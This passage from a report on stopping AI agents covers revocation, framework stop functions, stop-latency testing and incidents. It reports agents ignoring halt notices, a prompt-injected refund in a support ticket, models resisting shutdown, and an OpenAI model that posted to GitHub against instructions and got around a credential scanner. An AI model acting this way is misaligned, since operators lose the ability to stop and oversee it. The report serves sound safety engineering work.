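The study also includes a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. An early version used the order of the search results to determine which was older. With one memory system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, raising the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports a conflict when it cannot determine which is older. With Zep, this version reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

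The 43% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents follow old rules, because the choices were artificial and the test placed both policies in memory. But the experiment does show that changing a rule in memory is a poor substitute for changing a permission. A release system that enforces a two-reviewer requirement will reject a release with only one reviewer, regardless of what the agent remembers.

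### Delay, central services and outages

For most agents, the extra time is small. Model calls in Deochake's tests took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so a check with an issuer 50 milliseconds away would add less than 4% to each call. His heartbeat checks added 0.71% to the total time of five tasks. With a count limit, the added time depends on how many actions the agent takes between renewals. Renewing every 50 actions means an extra request for 2% of actions, and renewing every 10 means one for 10%.

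Dependence on a central service is more serious. If every request needs the issuer's approval and the issuer fails, the receiving system must either accept requests it cannot verify or refuse them all. Eager revocation has a similar problem, because one unreachable agent can leave the issuer waiting indefinitely for confirmation. Leases and count limits let agents continue through a short outage, but for the same reason they let a revoked agent continue for a while.

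Heartbeats remove the need to contact the issuer for each request, but the controlling agent must still deliver them. With the settings above, a legitimate group of agents loses access after about 40 seconds without a heartbeat, possibly halfway through a task. Occasional lost heartbeats matter much less. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents with 10% of heartbeats lost, the system wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. However, sub-agents could keep using the stored heartbeats after the controlling agent stopped, so the operator would have to add the time they cover to the worst-case delay or be able to replace the key.

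How agents forward heartbeats can matter more than how many are lost. When each simulated agent forwarded heartbeats to three others at random, about 11% of the agents never received them, and the system refused those agents' legitimate requests. Forwarding to five others eliminated the problem.

Operators can use different rules for different actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes refusing all high-consequence actions when fresh revocation information is unavailable, and setting a maximum age for any stored copy. *Provable Authority* sets different maximum ages depending on the transaction's risk, and checks them when someone relies on the credential, such as at the start of a payment. The customer-records company could let its agents look up addresses during an outage but not issue refunds. It would have to decide this in advance, because otherwise an attacker who can cause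 an outage could use it to keep a revoked credential working.

Fast revocation also makes mistakes take effect quickly. In another of the *Optional Traps* tests, a legitimate agent used the decoy credential it found even though it already had the correct key, and the gateway revoked the agent's access. An operator that automates revocation therefore needs a quick way to restore an agent's access by issuing a new credential, so that the old one stays invalid.

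## Why do agents go on acting after a stop command?

Revoking a credential stops an agent only at the systems that check that credential. Agent frameworks, the software that carries out a model's tool calls, usually give operators more direct controls, such as functions to pause, cancel or time out a run. An agent can keep acting after such a command because the framework is still carrying out calls the model has already made, or because the command was only a message, which the model read before continuing with its task.

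### What a stop function should guarantee

Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, tests the framework's part in this. Khan argues that the names and documentation of the stop functions imply a contract with four parts:

- While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs a decision takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- Resuming a paused run does not repeat an action that has already taken effect.
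- After a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. In the main tests, Khan gave each framework a fixed script of calls instead of using an AI model. A model might choose different calls each time, which would make it unclear whether the model or the framework had caused a late effect. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

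| Framework | Parallel action ran during approval pause | Action repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
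| CrewAI | Has no approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Effect came before the late timeout report |

No framework kept the whole contract, but several passed individual tests. The failures are therefore avoidable, at least one at a time.

### An action that runs during an approval pause

Suppose the agent that edits customer records has to close an account. In one step, it makes two calls, one to delete the account and one to e-mail the customer that the account is closed. The company requires approval for deletions, so the framework pauses only that call and sends it to a member of staff for approval. She rejects it, but the e-mail was sent before she read the request.

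Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to measure which actions escape in this way. Each workflow had one approval gate and one to three actions with effects. LangGraph divides a workflow into steps and runs everything in a step at the same time.

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
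| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The gate held every action set to run after it, but none that ran in parallel with it. A faster reviewer could not have stopped the parallel action, because it finished before LangGraph returned control to any program that could have delivered the reviewer's answer.

LangChain, which makes LangGraph, tells developers that its interrupt function will "pause graph execution" (the graph is the whole workflow) and wait indefinitely for an answer. It doesn't explain there what happens to actions on parallel branches. A user named gui, in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, asked how a failed safety check could immediately stop an agent running beside it. Another user, Pawel, replied that an interrupt never stops a parallel branch, but that raising an ordinary error makes LangGraph cancel the branches still running.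 Pawel also warned that the agent may already have sent unsafe text to the user by the time the check fails. He recommended that a check that has to come first run before the agent starts.

### An action that runs twice

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card $40 and then, in the same step, asks staff to approve an overseas shipment. When they approve it, the framework reruns the step from the beginning and charges the card again.

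Both versions of LangGraph failed in this way. LangChain documents that any code before the pause runs again when the run resumes. It advises developers to put side effects after the pause, move them to a separate step or make them idempotent (safe to repeat). In another thread on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer wrote that making some work run only once would mean splitting steps in two, and asked whether LangGraph had a supported way to detect that a run had resumed.

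In Khan's tests, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by saving completed work and restoring it after the pause.

### Effects after a cancellation or timeout

A cancellation can fail because of how a developer wrote the tool. In Python, an asynchronous tool gives control back to the framework while it waits, for example for a reply from a mail server, and the framework can cancel it then. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes, so frameworks usually run it on a worker thread, which they cannot safely interrupt. If the operator cancels the run while such a tool is preparing an e-mail, the framework reports the cancellation, but the thread still sends the e-mail.

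All five Python frameworks let a tool's action take effect after cancellation when the tool ran on a worker thread. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly. LangGraph.js did not, because JavaScript cannot interrupt such work once it has started. An operator looking at two e-mail tools would have no reason to expect cancellation to work for only one of them.

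A timeout can also fail to stop an action that has already started. Suppose a refund has a 10-second limit. The framework reports a timeout at 10 seconds, but the payment provider accepts the refund at 12 seconds. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure may try again, and the customer gets two refunds unless the provider recognises the repeat.

The frameworks varied most on this test. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program, and their failures are partly a result of that setup. OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a timeout on a blocking tool, so a developer finds out before release that the limit would not work. CrewAI reported the timeout accurately, but only after the late tool had finished. By then the tool's effect had already happened and the caller had waited past its deadline.

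Khan ranks late effects after a cancellation or timeout as less severe than the approval failure, since they usually involve only the action in progress. That one action can still be costly if it is a large payment.

### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can occur only when a model sends several calls at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o sent the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%, and DeepSeek V4-flash never did in 975 runs.

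Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and used the three tasks that had produced the most parallel calls. Each model had 300 runs:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

Whenever a model sent the calls together, the consequential action took effect during the pause. But in these runs, Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a company attaches the pause to the consequential action itself, LangGraph holds that action, as it held all 363 actions behind a gate, and only the lookups go ahead. The 215 leaks show that models send parallel calls and that LangGraph doesn't hold the calls beside a paused one, but not that an agent carried out an action that was itself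 awaiting approval.

The danger is greater when a model sends two consequential actions together and only one needs approval, as with the deletion and the e-mail. This seems uncommon on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an independent set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of 71 turns that contained a consequential action, none also contained a harmless lookup. Claude never sent two changes together, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 turns.

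The task can matter more than the model's habits. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, the model sent both changes at once in all 500 runs. Khan picked those jobs for that reason, but similar ones exist elsewhere. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks include at least two changes.

An attacker can also cause the parallel calls. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. LangGraph carried out the refund during the pause in all 121 of those runs.

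A company could prevent many of these leaks by requiring approval for every consequential tool. LangChain supports several pauses at once, but Khan cites an open issue in which answering one of two pauses in a step makes the step run again.

### Temporal, a different kind of engine

Developers who need reliable workflows often use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed action so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, the best-known engine of this kind.

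Temporal did not repeat a completed action, even when Khan shut down the program during the approval pause and made a new one replay the workflow's whole history. The new program read the recorded result instead. The other three problems remained. A parallel action took effect during the approval pause. The agent frameworks' documentation implies that such an action would wait, but Temporal's does not. An action that ran past its time limit still took effect after Temporal had reported the timeout.

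In Temporal, a running action can send progress messages called heartbeats, and Temporal delivers a cancellation in its reply to a heartbeat. An action that sent heartbeats learned of the cancellation and stopped, while one that sent none still took effect after the caller had seen the run as cancelled. Moving an agent to Temporal would solve the repetition problem, and would solve the cancellation problem for tools that developers write with heartbeats, but developers would also have to rewrite how the agent's workflow runs.

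### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that there are only three options when a framework runs actions in parallel and pausing one leaves the others running. The framework can make the other actions wait, which gives up the speed of running them together. It can let them go ahead, which is the leak. Or a component can hold each effect until it has checked whether the effect is allowed. A framework could include this component, but Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that it can serve several frameworks and keep working when they change.

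A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, asks the gate for permission before the tool acts. The request identifies the run, gives a key for the particular effect (such as "refund for order 881") and states whether the effect needs approval. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect in this run, it refuses the repeat.
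3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

The gate holds back only the effect of an action, so the agent can continue with lookups. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can also keep running, but the gate blocks the e-mail it tries to send. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live-model runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause.

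A gate that blocked everything would produce the same result, so Khan also measured whether legitimate work got through. In 20 τ-bench conversations, the gate released all 20 of the agent's changes. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk before replying, which preserves the gate's refusals through a crash, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate test. A more significant drawback is that agents can't make any changes while the gate is down, because the wrapper treats a missing reply as a refusal.

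Khan proved the gate's rules correct in a mathematical model and found no difference between the model and the real program over 12 million random operations. This is good evidence that the gate decides correctly about the requests it receives, but it doesn't cover effects that never reach the gate.

### What the gate depends on

The gate works only if every effect has to pass through it. A developer who forgets to wrap one tool leaves a way around it, and nothing warns the operator. Khan's remedy is to run the tools under operating-system rules that let them connect only to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with a visible error the first time it tries to connect to anything else. These rules cover only network traffic, so tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

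If the software creates a new key for every attempt, the gate treats a repeated refund as a new one and releases it. If two different refunds share a key, the gate wrongly refuses the second, though someone will notice that error.

The gate also can't recall an effect it has released, so its position matters. In the customer-records example, a session had queued its last edit before the engineer withdrew the credential. A gate between the agent and the queue would already have released that edit, but one between the queue and the database would have refused it if the queue passed on the run's identity and the engineer's command had cancelled that run. Refusing late effects at one gate still doesn't establish quiescence, since other paths may hold work.

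### How far to trust these results

*Stop Means Stop* has a single independent author, Khan, who also designed the gate that the paper recommends. The maintainers of the six frameworks do not appear to have replied publicly. Khan describes the failures as mismatches between what the functions seem meant to do and what they actually do, and leaves the maintainers to judge which are bugs.

Khan found some outside support in the public issue lists of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, which contained 13 reports of related failures. Six concern repeated work, two concern runs that continued after cancellation, and five concern parallel approval pauses. None of those five describes an action taking effect while a person was still deciding. The evidence for that comes from Khan's own tests, although Pawel's explanation of LangGraph's design is consistent with it.

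LangGraph's developers have also merged a fix for single pauses and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but a request for a general solution remains open. Separately, Khan reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make it repeat an action on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed fixes are pending.

### Asking a running agent to stop

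All of these failures happen in the layers below the model, which may not receive the stop command at all. An operator can also tell the model directly to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey such a message mid-task.

The agent had to choose its own commands to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions for AI agents to issue no further commands, report what they had done and return control to the operator. In some trials Munirathinam added the notice to the output of the agent's last command, as a server might, and in others he inserted it as a message in the conversation. An agent counted as stopped only if it ran no more commands.

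| Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the 40 trials of the original test, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all of the remaining work. When the notice was moved into the conversation, they acknowledged it every time, but they typically finished the check and wrote the summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini usually stopped at once. It completed the whole check in all 10 trials without a notice, so it was not simply finishing early.

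The test may exaggerate the problem. The remaining commands were few and harmless, and the strict measure counts an agent as failing even if it runs two more of them and then reports the halt, which is arguably winding down. A longer task might make agents more or less willing to stop, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But if the same agents had been editing records, the 2.5 extra commands could have entered that many more wrong addresses.

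Ignoring a notice in command output is also partly a safeguard, because a model that obeys every instruction it finds there is open to prompt injection. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use such notices to manipulate agents. The operator needs a channel that the model can distinguish from ordinary data. Even that would not have stopped the two OpenAI models, which noticed every message in the conversation but obeyed none of them.

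Agents were more likely to withdraw before starting a task than in the middle of one. When a server's login notice banned automated access, four models withdrew without running a command in 66 of 80 trials, with rates from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini was the least obedient at login but far more obedient than GPT-4o-mini in the middle of a task, so an operator can't infer a model's obedience at one stage from its obedience at the other. Other research has found that some models will resist a shutdown to finish a task.

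### Removing the ability to act

Munirathinam then had a small program read the result of every tool call and end the agent's loop as soon as it found the halt notice, before the model could choose its next action. He tested this with six models and simulated tools, and compared it with letting the model decide whether to stop.

| | Program ends the loop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stopped | 120 of 120 | 28 of 120 (23%) |
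| Further actions after the notice | 0 | 195 |

Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops. The program's perfect score follows from its design, as Munirathinam points out, since a model that gets no further turn cannot make another call. The score confirms that the program worked with six real models, and the program did not stop any of the 60 runs that had no notice. But anyone who can insert the notice into a tool's output can stop the agent, so an operator would want some proof of who sent it.

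Ending the agent's loop prevents new tool calls, but it does not recall those already sent. With real tools, an e-mail on a worker thread could still go out, as in Khan's cancellation tests. Ending the loop also does not stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere. An operator who needs to be sure that the actions stop has to block them at the systems that receive them.

| Way of stopping the agent | What it relies on | What can still happen |
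|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The model's cooperation | The agent finishes its task first |
| Ending the agent's loop | Control of the program that runs the agent | Calls already sent take effect |
| Refusing the run's effects at a gate | Every effect passing through the gate | Effects already released go ahead |
| Withdrawing the credential | Receiving systems learning of it, or the credential expiring | Work that has passed the check goes ahead |

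Asking the agent to stop is still useful because an abrupt stop can leave a job half done. For example, an address might be changed in the customer database but not in the billing system. An agent that cooperates can make the second change and report where it stopped. But if the agent is writing wrong addresses, it can write more while the company waits for it to cooperate, so the company should block its edits first and ask for the report afterwards.

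## How is the time to stop tested?

A stop test withdraws a working agent's authority many times and records when its last effect commits in each trial. The example company could run this test on its customer-records agent before moving more sessions to the new version.

### A procedure for the customer-records agent

The company needs copies of the customer database, the billing system and the mail server, filled with invented customers. The queue, servers and credential service should match the real ones, and each edit has to carry the identity of the session that requested it. The test then has six steps:

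1. Before the first trial, write down the limit, such as 60 seconds, and how long to keep watching after each revocation.
2. Start 50 sessions on realistic customer requests.
3. At a random moment, withdraw the version's credential and note the time of the command.
4. Watch the receiving systems until the time is up, and record when each effect under the withdrawn authority commits.
5. Look for anything that could still act, such as running processes, queue entries, scheduled jobs and working credentials.
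6. Restore the copies and start the next trial. In some trials, skip the revocation to see what the agents do when nobody stops them.

The times have to come from the receiving systems because the agent's own software can report a stop that has not happened. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an interruption came four seconds into a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) recommends an independent verifier for the final checks, with criteria and records that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter.

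The company has to watch for longer than work can wait on any path. If the queue retries failed deliveries for 15 minutes, a 10-minute watch could miss the last edit. A 20-minute watch would cover the queue but not a job that runs every night. To catch that job, the tester would have to find it in the schedule or move the test system's clock forward.

A tester who always revokes between customer requests will never interrupt an edit halfway, so the timing should be random. But random trials can easily miss short, dangerous moments. Suppose a session spends 50 milliseconds of every 10 seconds between the permission check and the commit. A random revocation has a 0.5% chance of landing there, and 299 single-session trials have a 22% chance of all missing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with crash tests, recommends interrupting an agent at named points, such as after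 it sends a request but before the outside system commits the effect. The company can use random trials to measure ordinary stops and add targeted trials to look for rare faults.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) sets the model's requests in advance of each fault test, which makes it easier to trace a late effect to its cause. The company still needs trials with live sessions, because a real agent may retry or switch tools after a refusal.

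### Conditions to cover

A stop that works on a quiet afternoon may fail when something else has gone wrong. The company should repeat the test under at least these conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Call in progress | Make the database wait 30 seconds before committing | The edit commits after the stop |
| Parallel calls | Use requests that need an edit and an e-mail together | The stop reaches only one call |
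| Sub-agents | Have sessions delegate part of the work | A sub-agent's credential still works |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | Leave edits in the queue and schedule others for later | The queue delivers them under its own login |
| Cached tokens | Have every server check the credential just before the revocation | A server relies on its stored answer |
| Automatic restart | Crash a process as the command goes out | The replacement resumes the old task |
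| Network split | Cut one server off from revocation messages | That server keeps accepting edits |
| Overloaded control service | Flood the credential service with requests | The command waits behind them |

Lu adds a less obvious case, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would then start that task.

To test a network split, the tester has to cut only the path that carries revocations. If the server also loses contact with the agents or the database, no edit can go through, and the stop will seem to have worked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* describes a test on 16 machines, including eight gateways and two relay servers that each passed revocations to four gateways. A firewall rule blocked one relay's messages to its gateways but left all other traffic alone. That relay confirmed and stored the revocation,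 yet its gateways let through all 112 calls sent to them in each of 30 rounds. Once the rule was removed and the revocation arrived, the gateways refused every call.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, creates network faults such as lost data and frozen machines. It replays the same random sequence of faults for each system it compares. The company could likewise replay one sequence of faults before and after a repair to check whether the repair made the stop faster.

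### Clock error and unclear results

Different machines usually timestamp the revocation command and the last edit. If the database clock is two seconds behind, a 61-second stop is recorded as 59 seconds and appears to meet a 60-second limit. The company can allow for this by adding the largest possible clock error to every measured stop time. In the 16-machine test, the clocks had to agree to within 10 milliseconds.

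Another solution is to write a marker in each receiving system and send the revocation command as soon as all of them have accepted it. In each system, the marker and the last edit then get their times from the same clock. The measured time to stop will be slightly too long, which is safer than too short.

Some trials produce no stopping time. If edits are still arriving after 20 minutes, the company has to count the trial as over the limit, since leaving it out would remove one of the worst results.

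A trial can also end without a late effect because the agents had nothing left to do. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, three of the 20 agent runs with normal delivery ended before the agent tried another call, so only 17 tested whether the gateways would refuse one. Santos-Grueiro found that two models often reached their execution limits before the action under study, even when nobody had revoked anything. The company should count a trial only if the sessions had unfinished work when the command went out. The trials without a revocation show how many edits that work would normally produce.

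If a receiving system's log is missing, the result is indeterminate, and the company should count it as a failure. Suppose 20 of 319 trials have incomplete logs. The other 299 are not a fair sample of all stops, because an overload that slowed a stop may also have destroyed its log.

### How many trials are enough

The calculation for clean canary runs also applies to stops. If 99% of stops finish within the 60-second limit, the chance that 299 independent trials all do so is 4.95%. If all 299 trials finish within the limit, the company can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops under the same conditions will also finish in time.

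| Share of stops within the limit | Trials needed, with none over it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one of the 299 trials goes over the limit, the result supports a claim of only about 98.4%. The company could plan to allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials to support 99%.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes 100 trials for each of 23 faults and reports the average results. The trials tested how AI systems cope with faults, not how fast they stop. If a stop test had no failures in 100 trials, it would support a claim of about 97% reliability.

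Stopping 50 sessions with one command counts as one trial, because a single slow server can delay them all. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 2% of trials include a network split, 299 trials contain about six, which is too few to support a useful claim about stops during a split. Running 299 trials for each of the eight conditions would take about 800 hours at 20 minutes a trial, or a little over three days with ten copies of the test system running in parallel.

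### Why an average misleads

Suppose the company runs 1,000 trials. In 980 of them, the stop takes 2 seconds. In the other 20, an edit is waiting in a queue that delivers every 10 minutes, and the stop takes the full 10 minutes.

| Measure | Stopping time |
|---|---|
| Median | 2 seconds |
| Average | 14 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 2 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 10 minutes |
| Longest | 10 minutes |

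The average stop time of 14 seconds is well under the 60-second limit, but no stop took 14 seconds, and one in 50 took 10 minutes. The 95th percentile doesn't reveal these slow stops either, because they are only 2% of the total. A test with only 30 trials would have a 55% chance of missing them.

NHIMG's *How should security teams measure detection latency for AI agent incidents?* also recommends percentiles, along with a separate time for each stage of the response. In this example, separate times would show the delay in the queue. The harm calculation needs a maximum, so the company should use 10 minutes or fix the queue.

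### Testing at the size of the next stage

The company should not widen a rollout until its stop has passed the test at the new size. In the earlier example, a company that could repair 500 harmful edits could run 33 sessions if it needed two and a half minutes to detect, decide and stop. Suppose the company assumed that stopping would take one minute of that. Before moving from 10 sessions to 33, it runs the trials with 33 simulated sessions. If the trials show that stopping can take five minutes, the limit falls to 12 sessions, and the company cannot expand to 33. Lu also recommends checking again whenever the relevant configuration changes.

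A result from 10 sessions may not hold for 1,000 because the sessions share queues and servers. Suppose the queue can deliver 20 edits a second. Ten sessions produce one edit a second, so the queue stays empty. A thousand sessions produce 100 a second, so after 10 minutes 48,000 edits are waiting. If the stop command comes then and the queue doesn't check authority before delivery, it will keep delivering edits for another 40 minutes.

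### Airlock, an experiment on selective stops

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to block only the actions that depend on faulty data, and tested it at several sizes. The main testbed had three sites on two computers, with up to seven agents following fixed scripts. A second testbed used real lamps and live AI models. The researchers planted a fault and, in most tests, triggered an alert that named its true source, so those results do not include the time taken to detect the fault or any errors in detecting it.

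The researchers judged the runs by records kept where the agents' actions took effect. In 20 runs with Gemma 4 and three commercial models, the agents produced 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, but none with Airlock. The researchers later compared Airlock's log with the lamps' own history. All 1,870 lamp changes matched a logged command, and none of the 704 commands that Airlock withheld reached a lamp.

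Airlock's 400-millisecond planning limit for control commands came from a pilot. The researchers first assumed 150 milliseconds, but in the pilot the slowest 1% of commands took at least 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site. In the main runs, the delays were about 2.3 seconds, which Airlock could tolerate because it waits for confirmation before it declares the fault contained. An operator who used 400 milliseconds to calculate harm would have underestimated the delay by a factor of almost six.

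The researchers also compared Airlock with LangGraph's own controls:

| Control | Runs with no harmful effect after the alert | Healthy work kept without repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block the fault and resume | 6 of 18 | Median not reported |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier point | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, pause all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
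| Airlock, block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph could stop the harm, but only by discarding or repeating most of the healthy work. The two systems ran different numbers of tests, but on matched runs Airlock's selective mode kept 96 percentage points more work than cancelling did and 82 more than returning to an earlier point. Even if all 42 clean runs were independent, they would support a claim about only 93% of cases. The evidence is weaker than that because many runs repeated the same few workflows.

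Zhan and colleagues had predicted that no harmful effect would follow a confirmed stop at any size. The scaling test, in which Airlock never confirmed a stop, used 63 agents:

| Sites | Runs | Runs with no harmful effect after the alert | Typical time to confirm a command | Delay before records reached the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 39 ms | 27 to 35 s |
| 32 | 10 | 0 | 37 ms | 33 to 70 s |
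| 63 | 6 | 0 | 38 ms | 52 to 91 s |

These stops would have looked excellent in a test that measured only confirmation times, despite the late records. The paper's text and table give different delays, but both show tens of seconds. A simulation had predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, because it assumed that records reached the controller instantly.

The researchers list five changes to their plan, all made before they scored the results:

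- They raised the limit on command times to 400 milliseconds.
- They ran the LangGraph comparison on three of the seven workflows.
- When Airlock's own detector raised an alert before the scheduled one, they counted from the earlier alert.
- In a smart-home test, they counted correct answers instead of all answers.
- They ran the scaling test with 16, 32 and 63 sites after the software could not handle the waiting connections with 3 and 8.

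The predictions were kept in an internal log, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were made. The reported results do include several failed predictions, among them the one about scale.

### Stops on machines and trading systems

Engineers who apply the machine-safety standard ISO 13855 use the highest of 10 measured stopping times. For a system with unpredictable delays, 10 trials would support a claim that covers 74% of stops. Ten trials are more reasonable for a machine, because the same brake stops it each time and wears out gradually. An agent's stop may depend on a different queue or server in each trial.

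The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 also requires that releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The company can test the equivalent by issuing the agent a new credential and checking that old queued edits remain blocked.

Trading firms face a problem closer to that of AI agents, since their software can send many orders before anyone reacts. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Every year, the firms must test whether their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading.

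The regulation sets no maximum number of seconds for the cancellation, but the company could use the same doubled load in its own test. If it had 1,000 sessions at its busiest time, it would test the stop with 2,000.

### Live drills

A drill stops the real agent, or a test agent working alongside it, and includes the people who would have to respond. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for a broadband provider. An employee asks a test agent to make harmless simulated changes, then withdraws its permission while a supplier notification and an account update are still pending. Someone independently checks whether the pending actions and delegated tasks stopped. The agent gets wider permissions only if it passes. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down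 drill and argues that it must include agents working as a team. Both are opinion pieces and report no results from drills.

Drills can reveal problems that a test on copied systems would miss. The engineer on duty may lack permission to revoke the credential, or nobody may answer the alert on a Saturday. The training organisation SANS asks security teams when they last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". A drill also shows whether staff can do the agent's work while it is stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recommends that defence programmes demonstrate this.

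Drills are too rare to replace the 299 trials. A company that passed one every month for a year would have evidence for a claim about only 78% of stops. Drills also interrupt useful work. If each session makes 6 edits a minute, a 20-minute drill delays 6,000 edits across 50 sessions, but only 1,200 in a canary of 10. Lu warns that a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks when records of an agent's tasks are incomplete.

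A false alarm has similar drawbacks, but it comes at an unplanned time. One 20-minute false alarm a week would take the agent out of service for about 17 hours a year. Stopping a shared AI model would affect many more people. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that this could disrupt workflows overnight if the trigger is too sensitive. Frequent false alarms may also make staff slower to respond to a real one.

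Selective stops are less disruptive but can still affect too much. When Zhan and colleagues tried Airlock on three coding agents that were revising a document, an outdated text reached a reviewer three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared message board as affected, because it tracks what an agent has read, not whether the text influenced its work. It also recalculated its response 23 times while the agents repaired the document. If an alarm about the customer-records agent were uncertain, the company could hold only the new version's edits. If the alarm proved false, staff could check the held edits and release them under a new credential.

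## What happened when real systems had to be stopped?

The public accounts of the incidents below don't give a revocation-to-stop latency. They usually give the times when the harm began, when someone noticed and when the operator acted, but not when the last effect committed. These times are often enough to show which stage took most of the time.

### OpenAI's long-running internal model

OpenAI had allowed only limited internal access to a long-running model when the model posted its results on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI says its earlier evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. In another case, the model got around a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential. The company paused access to the model, but its account gives no dates for the first unwanted action, its discovery or the pause.

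The small release revealed the fault early but did not contain all its effects. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but several people in the public contest had already seen it and used its method. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The copying did no harm, but if the model had posted confidential data, people would likewise have seen it before the page was closed.

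The model spent an hour looking for a way out before it made the submission, so a monitor that detected those attempts could have prevented the submission. OpenAI has since added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of single actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. The replays couldn't recreate the original conditions exactly, so the model did not always try the same thing again.

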